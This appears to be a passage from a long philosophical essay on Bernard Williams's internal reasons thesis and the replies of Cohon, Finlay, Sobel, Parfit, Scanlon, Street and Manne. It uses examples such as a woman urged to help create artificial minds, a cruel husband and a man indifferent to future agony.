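7. So rational deliberation would not give her the motive, and the external reason statement is false.

Williams calls it "very plausible" that all external reason statements are false, and doesn't claim to have proved it.

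Suppose, for example, that nothing in the woman's S responds to the welfare of artificial minds, a strong assumption about anyone. An advocate tells her that their happiness is a reason for her to help create them. If she came to believe him, she would feel some motivation to help. A good speech might persuade her, but good speeches also persuade people of falsehoods. The advocate needs a line of correct reasoning that would lead her to the belief whatever her initial motivations, and Williams thinks such reasoning would have nothing to start from.

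Williams considers the reply that a rational person may simply be someone disposed to do whatever she believes she has reason to do. That disposition would turn the new belief into a motive without help from her other concerns. He answers that this only puts off the problem. It explains what the belief would do once she had it, but not what she would be believing or how it could be true.

### Must every reason be able to explain an action?

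People often fail to act on their reasons, so Williams requires only that a reason could explain what someone does. Sobel, who calls this the explanation condition, considers several senses of "could". If it means only that the person might conceivably do the act, nearly everything passes, and we learn nothing about the person's reasons. If it means that the consideration might conceivably move the person to do the act, the condition is still too weak. Brain surgery could give someone a passion for counting blades of grass, so the considerations in favour of counting grass would pass too.

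Williams could exclude the surgery by adding that the consideration must move her through sound deliberation from her actual S, but this addition is the internal reasons thesis itself. Sobel concludes that the condition is either too weak to support the thesis or merely restates it.

Many philosophers accept as a platitude the related principle that a reason would move anyone who was fully rational. But this helps Williams only if a fully rational version of a person would have no concerns except those she could reach by deliberating from her actual ones, and his opponents deny this. The claim that every reason must be able to move the person who has it can also be doubted. We explain much of what people do by citing their reasons, but Finlay points out that we could do this even if some reasons occasionally had no power to motivate. For instance, people might have a desire to act on their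 reasons that usually operates but sometimes does not.

### Do only motives explain actions?

Cohon (1986), in *Are External Reasons Impossible?*, argues that the word "motivates" is ambiguous, and that this is why it sounds obvious that only something that motivates a person can explain her intentional actions. In the everyday sense, whatever inner cause gets a person to act motivates her, so any explanation of her action has to mention that cause. But Williams needs the word to refer to elements of S, since external reasons, as he describes them, can hold without any such element.

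Cohon thinks the claim is probably false in that sense. One of her examples is a man who packs a lunch one evening, as he always does, without connecting this with his plan to go to a restaurant with a colleague the next day. He makes the lunch on purpose, and habit explains why, but the lunch serves none of his aims. She adds that Williams can't assume the claim anyway, because if only elements of S explain actions, external reasons fail the explanation condition without further argument.

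Williams could reply that a habit is a disposition and that S includes dispositions. He later wrote that "nobody denies" that a person's S has to explain what she actually does. Cohon points out that the more S includes, the less there is to disagree about, until even someone who thinks that beliefs alone can give people reasons counts as an internalist. She also admits that her examples don't rescue external reasons, since none of the people in them is doing anything very sensible. Defenders of external reasons need examples of actions that are plainly rational but serve nothing in the agent's S.

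Most commentators attribute a stronger assumption to Williams, that nobody acts on beliefs alone, without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) calls this the Humean Theory of Motivation. On this standard reading, a person has a reason only if she could be motivated to act on it, and she could be so motivated only if she has a suitable desire, so she has a reason only if she has such a desire.

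This is a weak argument. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970, nine years before Williams's paper, that beliefs can motivate people without an existing desire. Jay Wallace has since objected that we can't settle what causes what by reflection alone, and Williams offers no evidence. Even if every motive did require a desire, thinking about a subject might create a new desire. The standard reading also fits the text badly, because Williams grants that believing something to be a reason can motivate a person.

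### Must deliberation start from what someone already cares about?

The argument depends mostly on the sixth step, which an externalist will deny. Perhaps someone who is indifferent to other people's suffering, or to his own future pain, is irrational just because he lacks that concern. A rational version of him would have it, even though nothing in his actual S leads to it. To rule this out, Williams has to assume that rationality depends on how people reason from their concerns and not on which concerns they have. Christine Korsgaard made this objection in 1986, arguing that anyone who doubts that reason can motivate people must already doubt that reason sets any standards for what their motives should be.

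Cohon adds that Williams can't rely on this step when he leaves the limits of deliberation so vague. Suppose the woman spends a year reading the letters of an artificial mind and comes to care what happens to it. She may have worked out what her existing sympathy for others implies, or she may have acquired a concern that doesn't derive from anything in her S. Unless we know where deliberation ends, we can't rule out that it sometimes produces concerns of the second kind. The vagueness did no harm while Williams was only describing internal reasons, but here he needs to be sure that no rational process can produce such concerns.

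Cohon defends Williams on one point. She doesn't think he applies a double standard by requiring that the new motive come from rational deliberation, even though a craving for gin gives a man an internal reason without any reasoning on his part. The craving itself entitles us to say that he has the reason, and before it arose he had none. An external reason is supposed to hold before any motive exists, so something else has to entitle us to say that the person has it. Williams assumes that only the results of correct deliberation could do this, though Cohon allows that there may be other candidates.

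The best reply to the charge of begging the question comes from Williams's later work. He conceded to John McDowell that it had been a mistake to single out "irrational" as the crucial word. But he insisted that a claim that someone has a reason must say something about that person in particular, and not just apply a general judgement to her. If an advocate tells the woman that any decent person would welcome artificial minds, and she is not a decent person, he has so far told her nothing about her own reasons. Externalists will want to know why a statement about her reasons has to be about her psychology. Finlay thinks that Williams had an answer, and that this answer was his argument from the start.

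### Finlay's reading

According to Finlay, the critics have been attacking an argument that Williams never gave. He connects Williams's actual argument to Donald Davidson's 1963 claim that the reasons that justify an action are a kind of explanation of it. The man who drinks petrol is a problem for Davidson, since his desire for gin explains what he does but gives him no reason to do it. On this interpretation, Williams solves the problem by changing what a reason has to explain. To believe that something is a reason for you to act is to believe that it explains why you would act, or would at least have some motive to, if you deliberated soundly. The fact that a glass contains gin is a reason for the man to drink from it because it explains why he would drink from it if his beliefs were true and his reasoning sound.

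Deliberating then resembles collecting evidence about oneself. The nurse considering a job abroad looks at what she cares about and works out what she would do after thinking clearly, and why. An external reason would have to explain why she would act after sound deliberation without depending on anything in her psychology, and nothing could do that. She might come to believe in an external reason, and the belief might move her, but it would still be false. If being disposed to act on such beliefs made them true, she could give herself a reason to count blades of grass just by believing she had one. Finlay compares this to Baron Munchausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

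Finlay also explains why Williams idealises people's factual beliefs and logic but not their morals. We tell people about their reasons to influence them. Telling an amoralist that she would do the right thing if she cared about morality puts no pressure on her. But telling her what she would do if she were better informed may well influence her, since anybody who deliberates wants to get the facts right.

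On this reading, Williams doesn't need the Humean Theory of Motivation, and he can let S include every disposition a person has. His target is also narrower than most readers suppose. He is arguing against philosophers such as Nagel, who agree that reasons must be able to move people but think people can recognise their reasons without relying on any facts about their own psychology. He assumes that his opponents accept the link between reasons and motivation.

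Finlay claims only to have found a better argument than the standard one, and he identifies its weakest point himself. Even if a reason is an explanation, it may explain why *to* act, or what would be good about acting, rather than why anyone *would* act. A child's grazed knee explains why to help her, and it seems to do so even for an adult who would walk past after perfectly sound deliberation. Williams could reply that this adult's "reason" is little more than the fact that things would be better if he helped, which nobody disputes. The externalist will say that a reason is just that kind of fact. I don't think Finlay's argument can settle this disagreement, because its first premise is already a view about what "reason" means.

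### Reasons that people have because they think badly

Robert Johnson raised a different objection to the thesis in *Internal Reasons and the Conditional Fallacy* (1999). He argued that it makes a mistake that Shope (1978) had identified in many philosophical definitions. The mistake is to define something by what would happen if a certain condition held, while overlooking that making the condition hold could change the thing being defined.

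The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a case from Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost, and he is prone to such irrational anger that he might smash his opponent's face with his racquet if he crossed the court to shake hands. This gives him a reason to stay where he is. If he were fully rational, he would not be in a rage, so he would have no such reason and would go over. So if people have only the reasons that would move them if they were fully rational, he has no reason to stay where he is. Hyun's *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* describes a Mrs Prideful, who would lose all her ordinary motives, even the motive to eat when hungry, if she realised that she was dealing with someone far more rational than she is.

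Williams can answer the squash case because he requires sound deliberation, not full rationality. The player can stay furious and still reason, from a true belief about his temper and a wish not to injure anybody, that he had better keep away. But the objection returns when the deliberation itself is faulty. A man who always persuades himself that he can afford the loan he is considering has a reason to let his sister check the figures. If he deliberated soundly about the loan, he wouldn't need her help, and so he would have no motive to ask for it.

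Finlay suggests that Williams could deny that these people have the reasons in question, because the facts behind them don't bear closely enough on what they are doing. That is hard to believe of the man with the loan. A better reply is to treat the sound deliberator as an adviser. A version of the man who could think clearly about money would advise the actual man, who can't, to ask his sister. Peter Railton and Michael Smith have developed views of this kind, and the imaginative adviser in Williams's later papers is close to them.

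Sobel agrees that this is the right way to connect reasons with desires, but argues that it defeats Williams's argument. Becoming fully informed can turn someone into a person with different reasons. If learning everything about wine would make me a connoisseur who prizes an expensive wine, it doesn't follow that I have a reason to buy it now, when it tastes to me exactly like the cheap one. So we should ask what my informed self would want for me as I am, not what he would want for himself. But then my informed self and I may never share a motive, and the reason need not be able to explain anything that either of us does.

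Sobel calls a reason "fragile" if becoming ideally informed would destroy it. His example is a peculiar taste that everyone is glad to have tried once and nobody wants to try again. People who know the taste would recommend it to people who don't, so those who haven't tried it have a reason to. Yet thinking about the taste itself could never move anyone to try it, because those who know it don't want it again and the others don't know what it is like. By Williams's official definition this is an external reason, although it depends entirely on what people want. Sobel notes that he read Johnson's paper too late to take account of it, and that Johnson makes a compelling case for some of the same conclusions.

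An internalist might object to the example. Someone who hasn't tried the taste can learn from her friends that she would be glad to have tried it, and this could move her through her curiosity. Her reason would then be that she would be glad, rather than what the taste is like. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, states Williams's view as the claim that people have reasons only for actions that will serve some motive of theirs. Fragile reasons don't threaten that claim, since tasting the stuff does serve a motive. But the claim is closer to Williams's first rough sketch than to his later definition, which requires a deliberative route to the act.

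Williams loses less here than it may seem, because Sobel is a subjectivist. He thinks that people have the reasons they do because of what is in their S, not merely that their informed motives are a reliable sign of their reasons. He keeps this view while giving up the link between reasons and explanation. If he is right, the woman who cares about humanity can no longer use Williams's argument, but whether she has a reason to accept replacement still depends on what she cares about.

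### What makes deliberation sound?

Everyone in this debate needs the notion of sound deliberation, but Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, argues that internalists are not entitled to use it. He asks whether a person's own desires determine what counts as sound deliberation for her.

If a person's desires determine which methods of deliberation are sound for him, then a man who wants to follow the rule of acting only on false beliefs deliberates soundly when he uses that rule. Yet nobody could follow it, because he would need true beliefs about which of his beliefs were false. The internalist also can't say that a sound method is whatever gets people what they want, because that returns us to the sub-Humean model and counts a lucky mistake as good reasoning.

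So the standards of soundness must hold whatever people want. But deliberating is something people do, so if everyone has a reason to deliberate in one way and not another, whatever they want, then everyone has at least one external reason. Lillehammer thinks that moving to an idealised adviser makes no difference, because the adviser must also deliberate in some ways and not others. He concludes that internalism is self-defeating.

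The internalist should deny that a standard of sound deliberation gives everyone a reason to meet it. Sums have right answers whether or not anyone has a reason to do them, and we can likewise call deliberation sound without implying that everyone has a reason to deliberate that way. Lillehammer discusses a similar reply, that these standards belong to reasons for belief and not to reasons for action. He answers that someone with no practical reason to meet the standards plausibly has no theoretical reason to think in one way rather than another. This seems wrong, because dark clouds are a reason to believe that it will rain even for someone who has no reason to think about the weather.

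Even with this reply, it is puzzling that sound deliberation should determine someone's reasons if she may have no reason to deliberate soundly. Williams answers that every deliberator wants to be right about the facts, but this doesn't solve the puzzle. Sobel thinks that subjectivists can do better but leaves the defence for another occasion. The puzzle gives externalism little support, though. Lillehammer himself says that he has given no grounds for believing in external reasons, and that nobody will have any until we know what makes deliberation sound.

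### What is left of the argument

Williams has not shown that external reasons are impossible. On the standard reading, he assumes either a disputed theory of motivation or a view of rationality that his opponents reject. On Finlay's reading the argument is much better, but it depends on a definition of a reason that an externalist is free to reject. The argument is strongest against people who hold both that a reason must be able to move whoever has it and that correct thinking would lead anyone to recognise it. It has little force against someone who thinks a fact can count in favour of a person's doing something even if it could never move that person, a position that Parfit's and Scanlon's counterexamples are meant to make attractive.

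Writing in 1986, Cohon rejects both halves of Williams's argument, but she believes he identified a task that defenders of external reasons had not yet carried out. The task is to find considerations that would move any well-informed person who thinks rationally, whatever she wants, and to be able to say what mistake she is making if she remains unmoved.

Williams allows critics to fault a person without claiming that she has a reason to act differently. They can call her inconsiderate, cruel, selfish or imprudent, or tell her that everything would be a lot nicer if she had other motives. He objects only when they say she has a reason to act differently, suggesting that she is irrational, but no longer claim that her own deliberation would lead her to do so. He calls this suggestion "bluff". He remarks that even the trouble with egoists "is not characteristically irrationality". An advocate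 of replacement may therefore tell the woman that she is hard-hearted towards artificial minds, and he may be right. If he also tells her that she has a reason to make way for them, whatever she cares about, she can ask him what mistake she has made.

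## How do Parfit and Scanlon reply?

Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon think that the woman could be making a mistake even if her facts and logic are correct, because she could be failing to respond to a reason. They argue that a fact can count in favour of doing something even if no line of thought would get the person to do it. They don't offer the line of thought Cohon asked for, one that would move any rational person whatever she wanted.

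Parfit (1942–2017), a British philosopher who spent his career at Oxford, made this case in a series of papers and in *On What Matters* (2011), mostly using examples about a person's own pain and death. Scanlon, an American who taught at Harvard, made it in an appendix to *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), using an example about a man who is cruel to his wife. The two were close allies, and in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism* Parfit credits Scanlon with showing that the most fundamental normative truths are about reasons rather than about right and wrong.

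### Where reasons come from

Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, describes a man who jumps into a canal without noticing that it is frozen. The ice is still a reason for him not to jump. Williams can accept this, since the man would stay on the bank if he knew about the ice. Williams and Parfit disagree about why the ice is a reason.

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) contrasts two kinds of theory. On desire-based theories, our desires or aims provide all our reasons for acting. On value-based theories, the reasons come from facts about what is good or worth achieving. Suppose a woman takes an aspirin for a headache. A desire-based theorist says she has a reason to take it because she wants the headache to stop and the aspirin will stop it. Parfit says the pain is itself a reason to take the aspirin, and also a reason to want the headache gone.

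Most people want to be rid of their headaches, so the two theories usually have the same practical implications. Parfit can also allow that our reasons often depend on our psychology. Someone who enjoys oysters has a reason to order them that someone who hates them lacks, because only the first would enjoy the meal. But Parfit denies that wanting something is what makes it worth having.

Parfit thinks that desire-based theories can't explain why they require full information. Their defenders appeal to what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts, but they need to explain why her informed desires should have more authority than her present ones. Parfit's own explanation is that facts about a thing give her reasons to want it or not, so she responds to those reasons better when she knows the facts. He argues that if facts gave nobody reasons to want anything, all our reasons would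 rest on desires that we have no reason to have. In *Are There Internal Reasons?*, Phan (2008) similarly asks why the man with the bottle of petrol should have a reason to drink gin just because he wants gin.

Parfit counts Williams as a desire-based theorist, which is only roughly right, because Williams's S includes more than desires in the ordinary sense. But Parfit's examples still apply to his view. Each describes someone with no deliberative route from his S to some act. If even one of these people has a reason to do the act, then having a reason doesn't require such a route.

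### The agony argument

The most important example in *On What Matters* is a man who faces great pain and doesn't mind.

1. He knows that some future event will put him in agony for a time.
2. He has thought about this with full information and without any error in reasoning. He still has no desire to avoid the agony, and it would frustrate no other desire or aim of his.
3. If his reasons depend on what he cares about, he has no reason to want to avoid the agony or to try to avoid it.
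4. But everyone has a reason to want to avoid, and to try to avoid, all future agony.
5. So reasons do not always depend on what the person cares about.

One objection is that nobody could be like this, because being in agony is partly hating what one feels. Parfit agrees that people hate agony while they are in it, but his argument is about what the man wants beforehand, and someone can be indifferent on Sunday to a pain he will hate on Thursday. It also doesn't matter if no such person has ever lived. Ordinary people want to avoid agony, so their behaviour can't show whether their reason to avoid it depends on wanting to. To test that, we have to imagine someone who lacks the desire.

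A desire-based theorist might appeal instead to what the man will want on Thursday, when he will be desperate for the pain to stop. But this goes beyond Williams's view, on which deliberation starts from what the man cares about now. Parfit would also ask why the man should take account of a desire he doesn't yet have and doesn't care about satisfying. If the answer is that everyone has a reason to care about their later desires, then at least one reason doesn't depend on present concerns.

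The appeal to Thursday still explains why the agony is bad by the fact that someone will want it to end. A theorist who takes this line gives up Williams's thesis but keeps the idea that reasons ultimately come from desires. Philosophers still debate this view. *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring* (Shemmer 2020) starts from Parfit's objection that desire-based theories cannot account for future reasons.

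Williams could deny the fourth step. He would say that the man is imprudent and that it would be better for him to avoid the agony, but that he has no reason to avoid it. Parfit has no further argument for the fourth step. He thinks we can be more certain of it than of any theory that conflicts with it. Williams argues in the same way when he relies on our certainty that the man in his own example has no reason to drink petrol.

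The argument is convincing about agony, but it doesn't carry over easily to other things. Few people are as sure that the beauty of an opera is a reason for everyone to hear it. A person's reason to avoid his own agony also doesn't show that he has a reason to prevent a stranger's, though Parfit believed that he has one.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes another strange character, a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one next Wednesday. He doesn't believe that Tuesday's pain will hurt less or that somebody else will feel it. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

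Many of us care more about the near future than the distant future, a milder oddity that Parfit (1995) called the "bias towards the near" in an interview. One can at least try to defend this bias, because nearness seems like something that might matter. It is much harder to see how the name of the day could matter. Parfit concludes that the man's preferences are irrational, though they don't rest on a factual mistake. If Parfit is right, a person's concerns can still be open to criticism after the kind of deliberation Williams describes.

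Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that we should imagine such characters in detail before we judge them. Richard Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out one of her interpretations, on which the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he happily books the operation, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets it. His earlier and later selves are then in conflict, and the earlier ones scheme to make the Tuesday self suffer. We can explain why this disturbs us without appealing to external reasons, because the man keeps defeating his own purposes.

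On the other interpretation, he doesn't mind the pain even on Tuesday, like a patient on morphine who reports that she still feels the pain but no longer cares about it. It isn't obvious that a sensation that never bothers him gives him a reason to do anything.

Chappell argues for a third interpretation. We can construct one by supposing that the man screams on the operating table and finds the pain as dreadful as anyone would, yet still thinks on Tuesday that he was right to choose it. His plans no longer conflict, so Street can't use such a conflict to explain our reaction. If he has a reason to choose Wednesday, it seems to come from what the operation would feel like.

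Street's more general defence covers all "ideally coherent eccentrics", people with bizarre values that fit together perfectly and rest on no false beliefs. The hardest case is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's imaginary Caligula, who wants only to make others suffer. Street accepts that he has a reason to torture people if he really is coherent. She thinks we resist this because we keep imagining a human being, whose cruelty would conflict with some affection or shame. In her view, a creature without such feelings would be so alien that we should be much less confident that it is making a mistake.

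This weakens Parfit's examples but doesn't refute them. Street is right that it is hard to imagine a person who cares only about making others suffer, and that we tend to give such a person ordinary human feelings without noticing. But agony is no harder to imagine when the person facing it is peculiar. Her view also implies that a coherent Caligula has overlooked no reasons, although the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him.

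### The unwanted medicine

In *Normativity* (2006), Parfit returns to Williams's example of a patient who needs medicine but has no interest in his health. Parfit points out that someone can believe in external reasons without believing that everybody has reasons to be moral. Some philosophers agree with Williams that a person who acts wrongly may have no reason to act differently, but still think that the patient has a reason to take the medicine, because it would save him from harm.

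Williams might ask what this adds to saying that the patient would take the medicine if he were prudent. Parfit replies that it adds a claim Williams denies, that the patient has reasons to care about his future. Since these are reasons for caring, his failure to care does not remove them, just as a man's refusal to believe he is ill does not remove the evidence that he is.

Parfit then tries to diagnose the disagreement. He considers two statements about a man who maltreats his wife and whom no amount of informed deliberation would change:

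1. This man has reasons to treat his wife better.
2. If he deliberated rationally on the facts, he would be motivated to treat her better.

Williams said that he found external reason claims "quite obscure". This makes sense if he thought that the first statement means the same as the second, since anyone who asserted the first and denied the second would then be contradicting herself. But an internalist could also hold that the two statements differ in meaning, and that the first is true only if the second is. She would then understand external reason claims and think them false. Parfit finds passages that suggest Williams took the two statements to mean the same, and at least one that suggests he did not.

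In *On What Matters*, Parfit concluded that he and Williams had been using the word "reason" for different concepts. Williams used it for a connection between an act and what a person would be motivated to do, while Parfit used it for a fact that counts in favour of the act. If he was right, much of their long dispute was not a real disagreement.

If Williams meant something different, his thesis may well be true of what he meant, and Parfit's man facing agony is no counterexample to it. Parfit's complaint then has to be that Williams's concept is of little use to someone deciding what to do. Suppose the patient has thought everything through, knows that he isn't moved to take the medicine, and asks whether he should take it anyway. If "you have no reason to" means only that sound deliberation would not move him, it tells him what he already knew and doesn't answer his question.

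Williams would reject this account of his view, since he never meant internal reason statements to be mere reports of what moves people. He could also say that the patient has nothing further to ask, because the patient can only answer the question from what he cares about. Parfit replies that the patient can also consider the years of life he would lose.

Williams can't see what "leverage" external reasons would give us over people like a fanatical Nazi, and he suspects philosophers of wanting to turn words into a coercive power. Parfit grants that many philosophers have hoped for arguments that would have to motivate everyone, and that Williams was right to reject this hope. But Parfit says that when we believe other people have reasons, our aim is "not influence, but truth". Even if the wrongness of what the Nazis did had no effect on them, they still acted wrongly. He thinks Williams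 confuses normative force with motivating force, and he finds the same confusion in many other philosophers, including the young Thomas Nagel, who was arguing for objective reasons.

### The man who does not care about his wife

Williams describes the cruel husband in his 1989 paper. A critic tells the man that he has a reason to be nicer to his wife. When he asks what reason, the critic says, "Because she is your wife." The man answers, "I really do not care." Nothing in his motivational set would lead him to treat her better. Williams lets us call him ungrateful, selfish, sexist, nasty or brutal, but denies that he has a reason to be nicer.

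In the appendix to *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon starts from the criticisms of the husband that Williams allows. To call the husband inconsiderate is to say that he ignores things he ought to take into account, such as his wife's distress. This accuses him of a deficiency, a failure to see that certain things are reasons. But it is hard to see how this could be a deficiency if they were not reasons for him. We don't think a man is deficient for ignoring his neighbour's shoe size when he chooses a holiday. Scanlon concludes that the husband does have a reason to treat his wife better, without trying to show that he would be moved if he thought harder.

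Scanlon avoids calling the husband irrational, because he reserves that word for people who fail to respond to what they themselves judge to be reasons, such as someone who thinks she ought to see a dentist but keeps putting it off. The husband makes no such judgement, so he is not irrational in this sense. Williams came to accept that the dispute does not depend on whether the husband is called irrational.

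Williams answers the argument about deficiency in his 2001 postscript. He accepts that the husband can't escape criticism by saying that these considerations do not apply to him because of his S. But he denies that they are "already the defective agent's reasons" and says "the problem is precisely that they are not". Scanlon thinks the husband is deficient because he doesn't see reasons he has. Williams thinks he is deficient because his S, unlike a considerate person's, doesn't make other people's distress a reason for him.

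Williams's answer is coherent. We can say that a person with no sense of humour has a deficiency without supposing that he overlooks reasons to laugh. But why is the husband's lack a fault rather than a mere difference, like having no ear for music? Scanlon can say that the husband misses something that counts in favour of treating his wife better. Williams has to say that the husband falls short of standards that we hold and have excellent grounds for holding. Anyone who thinks that calling something a deficiency means more than this will side with Scanlon.

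### From one's own reasons to other people's

Scanlon also argues from what people think about their own reasons. Suppose a kind husband decides not to tell a funny story at dinner because it would humiliate his wife. He judges that her humiliation is a reason for him to keep quiet. Scanlon holds that someone who judges that a fact is a reason for him is committed to thinking that it would be a reason for anyone else in relevantly similar circumstances. So the kind husband is committed to thinking that the cruel husband, who is about to tell the same sort of story, has the same reason to keep quiet.

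Williams can accept this principle as it stands, because it doesn't specify which circumstances are relevant. If a keen sailor thinks a good breeze is a reason for her to go down to the harbour, she must think it is a reason for other keen sailors, but not necessarily for people who get seasick, because her love of sailing is one of the relevant circumstances. Williams could say that the kind husband's concern for his wife is relevant in the same way, and that the cruel husband's circumstances are different because he has no such concern.

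The kind husband is unlikely to agree. He thinks his wife's humiliation would matter even if he stopped caring about her, and the sailor would not say the same about the breeze. Williams can reply that the husband's caring is a condition of his having the reason and need not be part of what he thinks about. But if the husband accepts this theory, he must believe both that her humiliation would matter whatever he felt and that it would give him no reason if he did not care. Williams can make these beliefs consistent only by separating what matters from what gives a particular person a reason.

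Scanlon's principle shows that people with ordinary moral views already believe in external reasons, but it doesn't show that those beliefs are true. Owen Wingrave's family think that the family tradition of soldiering is a reason for Owen to enlist, and they don't think this reason depends on anyone's caring about the tradition. By Scanlon's principle they are committed to thinking that every Wingrave has this reason, but they may be wrong that it is a reason for anyone. The principle also commits people to little where tastes and projects differ. Scanlon thinks that many things in life are worthwhile and that nobody has to respond to all of them, so a man who is bored by chess need not be missing a reason to play.

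### Reasons as a relation

In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), Scanlon analyzes claims about reasons as claims that a relation holds between four things. He writes the relation as R(*p*, *x*, *c*, *a*), which means that a fact *p* is a reason for a person *x* in circumstances *c* to do, think or feel *a*. For example, the fact that an edge is sharp (*p*) is a reason for a cook (*x*) who is reaching into a drawer (*c*) not to press her hand against it (*a*).

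This notation separates two kinds of claim. A "pure" normative claim says that *p* would be a reason for someone in *c* to do *a*, whether or not *p* is true or anyone is in *c*. A "mixed" claim adds that *p* is true and that someone is in *c*. Blunting the edge makes the mixed claim false, because the cook no longer has that reason, but the pure claim remains true. Scanlon thinks that pure claims do not depend on how the world happens to be. This view explains how people's reasons can change with the physical facts without supposing that physical facts produce normative ones by some mysterious process.

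The notation also offers a reply to Williams's complaint that external reason claims are not about the person in particular. The relation has a place for the person, so every claim about someone's reasons is about her. Her desires can also be part of *c* when they are relevant, as the sailor's are. Williams's thesis amounts to the claim that *c* must always include an S from which a sound deliberative route leads to *a*. Scanlon sees no ground for this requirement.

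Williams would not be satisfied, because his worry was what it means for the relation to hold of someone whom *p* could never move. Scanlon answers that *p* counts in favour of her doing *a*, and he doesn't think we can explain this in more basic terms. Catherine Wilson (2016), in *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy*, proposes a compromise that would add a fifth place to the relation. She holds that giving a reason always involves one person presenting it to another. The reason must belong to somebody's motivational set, but not necessarily the hearer's. On this view, when a friend tells the husband that his wife's misery is a reason to stop, the friend is voicing a reason of his own. Wilson keeps Williams's idea that reasons depend on what people care about, while allowing us to tell people that they have reasons they reject. Scanlon would object that the friend means to say something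 about the husband.

### Are there such facts?

Many philosophers doubt that the world contains the facts about reasons that Parfit and Scanlon describe. Parfit admits that such truths would be very unusual, since we can't test them by experiment or explain them by natural laws. Scanlon answers that each subject has its own standards for what exists. We decide whether there is a prime number between 7 and 12 by doing arithmetic, and whether something is a reason by thinking carefully about what counts in favour of what. The only outside restriction is that claims in different subjects mustn't conflict. Beliefs about witches fail because they make predictions about the physical world that science contradicts, but claims about reasons make no such predictions.

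Parfit also replies to the complaint that such facts would make no difference. The philosopher R. M. Hare asked readers to imagine one world with objective values and another where those values have been annihilated but people still care about the same things. He thought the two worlds would not differ at all. Parfit answers that we can't imagine both. If suffering is bad, it is bad in every possible world, just as 5 plus 3 makes 8 in every one. If nothing can be objectively bad, suffering is not bad in any. So Hare's test can't show that it makes no difference whether there are objective values. Parfit claims only that it makes sense to believe in normative truths, not that this argument proves there are any.

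Parfit thinks that doubts about reasons for acting prove too much. He said in an interview with the journal *Cogito* (Parfit 1995) that if there can't be reasons for caring and acting, there can't be reasons for believing either, and that we might then give up science as well as philosophy. Reasons for belief do seem to hold whatever a person wants. Brunero, in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, gives the example of someone who doesn't want to know how a film ends. If a reliable friend lets slip that it ends tragically, she has a reason to believe this, though believing it frustrates her desire.

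Julia Markovits draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison between reasons for belief and reasons for action. She argues that, apart from sensory experience, a person's reasons for belief depend on what she already believes, so her reasons for action should likewise depend on what she already wants. Brunero objects with the case of a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's notes, which record a severe allergy. Nothing the doctor believes suggests that the drug is dangerous, but the notes gave her a reason to believe that it was. He adds that careful people who lack information deserve to be excused, while people who lack concern do not. So a doctor who knows about the allergy and doesn't care has no better excuse than the one who didn't check.

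The comparison with reasons for belief shows that the idea of a reason that holds whatever one wants is coherent. But evidence is connected with truth, and belief aims at truth whatever the believer is like. It is much less clear that action has such an aim. An internalist could accept external reasons for belief and still ask what would play the part of truth for action.

### Sad but true?

Kate Manne defended internalism in her 2014 article *Internalism about Reasons: Sad but True?*, with an argument quite different from Williams's. She starts from P. F. Strawson's distinction between two stances we can take towards people. In the interpersonal stance we argue with them, resent them and listen to them. In the objective stance we treat them as something to manage or cure, as we might treat someone who is very drunk. Reasoning with someone about what to do belongs to the interpersonal stance.

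Brunero sets out her argument in steps. A reason for someone to do something is a consideration that their ideal adviser would be apt to cite in its favour while reasoning with them in an ideal way. The adviser is well informed, reasons well, wishes them well and is the person best able to get through to them. So a consideration is a reason for someone only if they would recognise it as one after such a conversation. Recognising a reason involves being motivated to some degree, so someone has a reason only if they would be motivated after their ideal adviser had reasoned with them.

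On Manne's view the adviser can be someone else, whereas some other theories require a better-informed version of the person herself. Manne also doesn't suppose that motives are the source of all our reasons. The wife's unhappiness is the sort of thing that can be a reason for the husband, but his complete inability to respond to it prevents it from being one. Once even the person best able to reach him has tried everything and failed, anyone who goes on telling him what he has reason to do is no longer reasoning with him, and it makes more sense to help his wife. Manne remarks that philosophers who discuss the example almost never consider the wife's point of view.

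The conclusion is sad because it means the worst people lack the reasons we most want them to have. Manne thinks it matters less than it seems. *Not by Reasons Alone* (Manne 2011), the doctoral thesis from which the article grew, argues that practical reason should not be the master concept in ethics. We can condemn the husband, restrain him or pity his wife without settling what his reasons are.

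Parfit and Scanlon will deny that a person's reasons end when we can no longer reason with them. Someone may stop citing a reason because repeating it has become pointless or insulting. A doctor who has told a patient forty times to stop smoking may eventually give up mentioning it, but the damage to the patient's lungs is still a reason to stop. Manne can reply that an ideal adviser would have found a way to raise the subject if there were a reason to stop. But this returns to the original disagreement, because it assumes that a consideration nobody could get across to the patient is not a reason. Hyun concludes from his counterexamples that we should reject Manne's way of deriving reasons from the practice of reasoning with people. Brunero finds that neither her argument nor the other new ones he examines gives sufficient grounds for internalism.

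### What they disagree about

We can test Parfit's suggestion that the dispute is about the meaning of "reason" on the cruel husband. Suppose both sides use "W-reason" for a consideration that sound deliberation from a person's S could lead him to act on, and "P-reason" for a fact that counts in favour of his acting, whatever he cares about. Parfit and Scanlon will agree that his wife's misery gives the husband no W-reason to be nicer. If they and Williams differed only about a word, Williams should agree that it gives him a P-reason. He would not, because he can't see what a P-reason could be beyond its being better if the man were nicer and other people's having reason to want him to be. Parfit and Scanlon think that it is something else, so they and Williams still disagree after separating the two senses of "reason".

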